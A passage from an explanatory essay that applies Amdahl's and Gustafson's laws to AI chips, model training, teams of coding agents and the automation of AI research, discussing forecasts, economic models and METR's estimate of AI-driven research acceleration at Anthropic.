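Lu calls part of a workload "value-scalable" if more computing keeps improving its result. Highly parallel work isn't always value-scalable. Drawing a scene at a fixed resolution is highly parallel, for example, but more computing adds little once the picture is complete. Let v be the value-scalable share of the workload and r the efficiency advantage of specialised circuits on the rest. Moving a small slice of the chip to specialised circuits saves time in proportion to (1 − v)(r − 1) and adds time in proportion to v. Specialisation therefore saves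 time overall only if r is greater than 1/(1 − v). If v is 90%, the specialised circuits must be more than ten times as efficient, and if v is 95%, more than 20 times.

Lu argues that AI has raised v, because larger models and longer computation keep giving better answers, and that designers should therefore favour programmable chips. The algebra is sound, but it assumes that value-scalable work can never run on specialised circuits, which is much of what Lu needs to show. Lu's evidence is the history of graphics chips and Google's AI chips, not measurements of v.

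Baumgarten (2026), in *How Numerical Errors Scale with Hardware*, comes closer to the question of training. Baumgarten fixes the running time, as Gustafson did, but asks how far the error falls instead of how much work gets done. Let e(x) be the error left after x hours of work on one processor. For a time limit of T hours on N processors, the proposed bound is proportional to

s × e(T) + p × e(NT)

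The first term does not depend on N. Baumgarten calls the error that would remain with unlimited processors the "parallelization bias", and only more time can reduce it. If the error falls with the square root of the work and s is 10%, then using 100 processors lowers the bound to 19% of its value on one processor, and adding more cannot bring it below 10%.

This resembles Amdahl's ceiling under Gustafson's own conditions, but the ceiling depends on how the parts are combined. Gustafson's formula adds up the work, so the 90.1-fold speedup from the earlier example would cut the same error to 10.5%, and more processors would keep reducing it. Baumgarten adds up the errors instead. Earlier experiments support the bound for some methods based on random sampling and some variants of gradient descent. Baumgarten argues that the bound should also apply to neural networks but does not test it on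 them.

Schaipp's results give a better reason to expect such a floor in training. Schaipp models the final loss as a constant plus three terms that shrink as the model, the batch and the number of steps grow, respectively. If a deadline fixes the number of steps, a larger batch can't reduce the third term. The formula predicts the best batch size well but predicts the loss less well at the extremes of the data, so the height of the floor is uncertain.

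### Work done and ability gained

Gustafson's law measures the amount of work done, which is the wrong measure for many purposes because a model's error falls much more slowly than the work grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the reducible loss, the part of the error that a perfect model would avoid, falls in inverse proportion to about the sixth root of compute. Halving it then takes about 64 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a million times. A scaled speedup of 1,000 means that the processors do 1,000 times as much work as one processor could in the same time, but this reduces the reducible loss only by a factor of about three.

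The usual reply is that people use a model for what it can do, not for its loss, and that larger training runs have produced abilities that smaller ones lacked. When OpenAI tested its GPT-3 models in 2020, the largest, with 175 billion parameters, got about 80% of three-digit additions right. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% right after training on the same amount of text.

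Part of that jump comes from the scoring, which counts a sum as wrong if any digit is wrong. If errors in different digits are independent, raising the accuracy on each digit from 45% to 93% raises the share of correct three-digit answers from 9% to 80%. The underlying improvement may well be gradual. But going from 9% to 80% turns a useless calculator into one whose answers are at least worth checking, so a developer can have good reason to pay for 64 times the work to halve an error.

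## Teams of AI agents and the automation of AI research

### The bet against Amdahl's law

Besides training models, AI researchers choose experiments, write code, prepare data and interpret results. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over all of it. In the group's model, research progresses five times as fast with an AI that is better than the best human programmers, and 25 times as fast with one that is better than the best human researchers. Later systems raise this to 250 and 2,000 times.

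Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. In the discussion below the post, he gave the example of AI research consisting of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so by Amdahl's law with s set to 1%, progress can speed up at most 100-fold.

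The forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this objection. In that version, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2. The forecasters replied that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress, because researchers would need fewer of them. This is a fair point, and it resembles Shi's sorting example, in which a better method reduces the total work. Newman doubted that this would work for every slow activity, and expected AI to learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to carry them out.

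Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the AI researchers in the forecast would also run faster. Suppose they work 30 times as fast as humans and there are 30 times as many of them. Even if they are no better than humans at the ten stubborn activities, and extra copies don't help, they finish those activities 30 times sooner. That raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. (The ceiling is generous. If the other 99% of the work divides perfectly among the copies, it goes 900 times as fast, and the whole job about 700 times.)

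Greenblatt keeps the job the same and speeds up the serial part, much as Hill and Marty wanted to do with faster cores, so this isn't Gustafson's argument.

Greenblatt thought computing power would be the real limit, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. An AI company's best employee may get ten times as much out of the same chips as the median employee. Extrapolating from that gap, Greenblatt guessed that much better AI researchers could make a fixed amount of computing power over 100 times more useful. Nobody has tested whether research skill can exceed the human range by that much.

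Newman then withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once a "superhuman AI researcher" exists. The forecasters had meant the term to cover every activity that could hold research up, so by definition no slow 1% would remain. Newman thought that a system this capable might take longer to build, and still found the largest speedups hard to accept because computing power, data and human experts are limited. Until such a system exists, the original example still describes a laboratory where AI helps with most activities but not all.

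### A different mix of work

Laboratories can also do more of whatever work AI has sped up, which is closer to Gustafson's argument. The idea came up in the discussion of Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. One commenter wrote that even if most employees work four times as fast, the company speeds up only as much as its remaining bottlenecks allow. Another replied that this holds only for true bottlenecks, where each unit of progress keeps requiring the same amount of slow work. Often, doing much more of the faster work can replace some of the slow work, or the slow work was worth doing only at the old relative speeds.

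The reply does not mention Gustafson, but it makes the same point, that people change the job when their tools change. It also depends on code being able to partly replace experiments, since otherwise a laboratory that writes more code without running more experiments would gain nothing. Gustafson needed no such assumption, because a finer grid at Sandia required hardly any more serial work.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how much such a shift might be worth. Anthropic had reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code. If research still needed code and other work in the old proportions, even instant coding could only double code output, because the other work would then fill all the available time.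 The eightfold increase therefore suggests that research now involves more code relative to other work.

Kwa then used a standard economic formula in which the two kinds of work can partly replace each other. Researchers still spend half their time coding but write eight times as much code per hour. With half the weight on code, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. For the old mix of work, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8. Gustafson's formula, which counts all the extra code as work done, gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5. Kwa's figure lies between them because extra code has some value in Kwa's formula, but less than the code researchers were already writing.

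The value of the extra code is uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and Kwa reports that people at METR now generate plenty of barely useful code that they would never have written by hand. If most of the increase comes from such code, the old bottleneck may remain. Kwa's best guess is a 2.5-fold gain per researcher from coding agents, though others at METR disagree.

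### Teams of one to five agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents follow Amdahl's law. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents projects of 20 coding subtasks, each with its own tests. The projects were a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data and a program for drawing an image. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

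Each project had three versions. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before. In the most serial version, 16 were interdependent. Mieczkowski and colleagues set the parallel shares at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows Amdahl's limits for five agents, along with what Gustafson's law would give if the parallel part grew fivefold and the serial part stayed the same.

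| Version | Parallel share | Amdahl's law, same job | Gustafson's law, larger job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parallel | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Most serial | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained the most on the most parallel projects and almost nothing on the most serial ones. The typical speedup on the most parallel projects was only about 2.2, and speedups overall were significantly below Amdahl's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude teams were not significantly below the limit. Some shortfall is unsurprising, since agents spend time exchanging messages and waiting for slow teammates.

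Teams that divided the work among themselves did worse than teams with assigned subtasks. Their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36, so the typical self-organised team took longer than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on subtasks before the code they depended on was ready. Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. Larger teams also sent more messages, a kind of overhead that Gunther's law adds to Amdahl's. However, self-organised teams lost less time to slow members, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work.

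On the most serial projects, teams with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, for a speedup of 1.13.

Every project had 20 subtasks regardless of team size, so the experiment did not test Gustafson's case. Mieczkowski and colleagues name his law as a subject for future work. A simple test would give five agents 90 independent subtasks instead of 18 and see whether they finish in the time one agent needs for the original project. They would take longer than that if combining their work took much longer for the larger project.

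### Routine problems and novel ones

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, presents Gustafson's law as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, because agents can handle a larger number of routine problems in the same time rather than finish a fixed problem sooner. Liang argues that this does not extend to work that requires new ideas.

Liang's model treats a task as a long series of decisions. An agent can make the routine decisions because it can predict what the person wants, but a person has to specify what to do in the novel ones. People also have to check the output and correct mistakes. If the novel share stays constant, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total still grows with the task. This human effort is the serial part of the job, and it grows as fast as the parallel part, so Amdahl's limit applies at any size.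 Gustafson's law applies only where almost nothing is novel and people hardly need to check the results.

Liang applies Amdahl's law to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a sequence of insights, the law allows at most a tenfold speedup. Liang says this matches the prediction, but a tenfold speedup turns a century into ten years, which is only the slow end of Amodei's range. Doing it in five years would require the insights to make up no more than 5% of the work.

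Liang acknowledges that the model's main result follows almost directly from its assumptions. The simulations in the paper only work out the consequences of those assumptions. Liang also says the result would fail if agents learned during a task, so that less and less of it was novel to them, or if automatic checks replaced much of the human review.

Liang's case against a rapid takeoff in AI research also depends on the claim that insights must come in sequence even when AI systems produce them. That seems right when each discovery builds on the last, but in a field with many open questions, researchers can pursue several at once. Liang also accepts that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human could get through a year of sequential insights in a few days. This speedup applies to the serial part of the work, as does the one in Greenblatt's reply to Newman.

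### Parallelization technology

At Sandia, every extra processor did useful work, but extra researchers can easily duplicate what others are doing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), though he names neither law. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but when two teams do the same research, the second team's discovery is mostly worthless because anyone can already use the first's. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

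In standard economic models of research, returns can diminish, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example.

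In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If current tools let at most 1,000 agents work productively in parallel, a million agents achieve no more than 1,000 do. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them is also research and takes time.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect such a limit in AI research. First, experiments, like training runs, contain steps that must happen in order, and more chips allow more experiments without making each one shorter. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. A laboratory cannot avoid the problem by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit.

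All this matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers find better algorithms, the algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and progress keeps accelerating. The usual models ask whether this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell adds the question of how fast parallelization technology improves, and distinguishes three cases:

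- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast stands.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Past growth rates cannot show which case is right. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so a shortage of researchers was the main limit. Automation could increase the number of researchers much faster than before, and parallelization technology might then fall behind.

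Trammell acknowledges that AI researchers would have several advantages over human ones. Each copy can become more capable, and develop better judgement about which research to pursue, much faster than a human can. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which in some economic models greatly affects progress. They should also be easier to coordinate, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number.

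Copies of one model currently tend to share biases, which makes a large team less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter AI models far more than anyone can alter a human brain, so AI teams should eventually be more varied than human ones.

The argument shows that a common kind of forecast omits an important factor, but it does not show that an explosion would be slow. Trammell does not estimate how fast parallelization technology improves, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. To find out, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work together before additional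 ones mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

Like Gustafson, Trammell would hold time constant, but would measure progress instead of work. Fixing the period also helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper behind the essay, Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Researchers could have found independent improvements at the same time, but probably had to find, one after another, those that build on each other.

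### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

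Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but laboratories also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that expansion separately reduces AI's share to below half. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found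 most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that labour would at first have had to become four to nine times as productive to double overall progress. Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas are running out. The calculation assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Cotra stresses that the figure refers to researchers who do everything ten times as fast, not to ten times as many researchers, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring more people, however many. If Tadepalli is right about the extra experiments, the necessary speedup is smaller.

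METR's figure puts only a loose limit on the serial share in Amdahl's law. If the law applied directly, a 1.9-fold speedup would mean that AI had left at most 53% of the work unaccelerated. The share that AI cannot accelerate could then be Newman's 1%, which would allow a 100-fold speedup, or 50%, which would limit progress to twice the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

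METR's figure does not test Gustafson's law either, because a benchmark index measures how capable the models are, not how much work went into them. Anthropic may have done the same kind of research sooner, or more research with a different mix of work. The growth in code suggests a different mix. Records of how researchers divided their time before and after they began using agents would be better evidence, and could go directly into Kwa's calculation.
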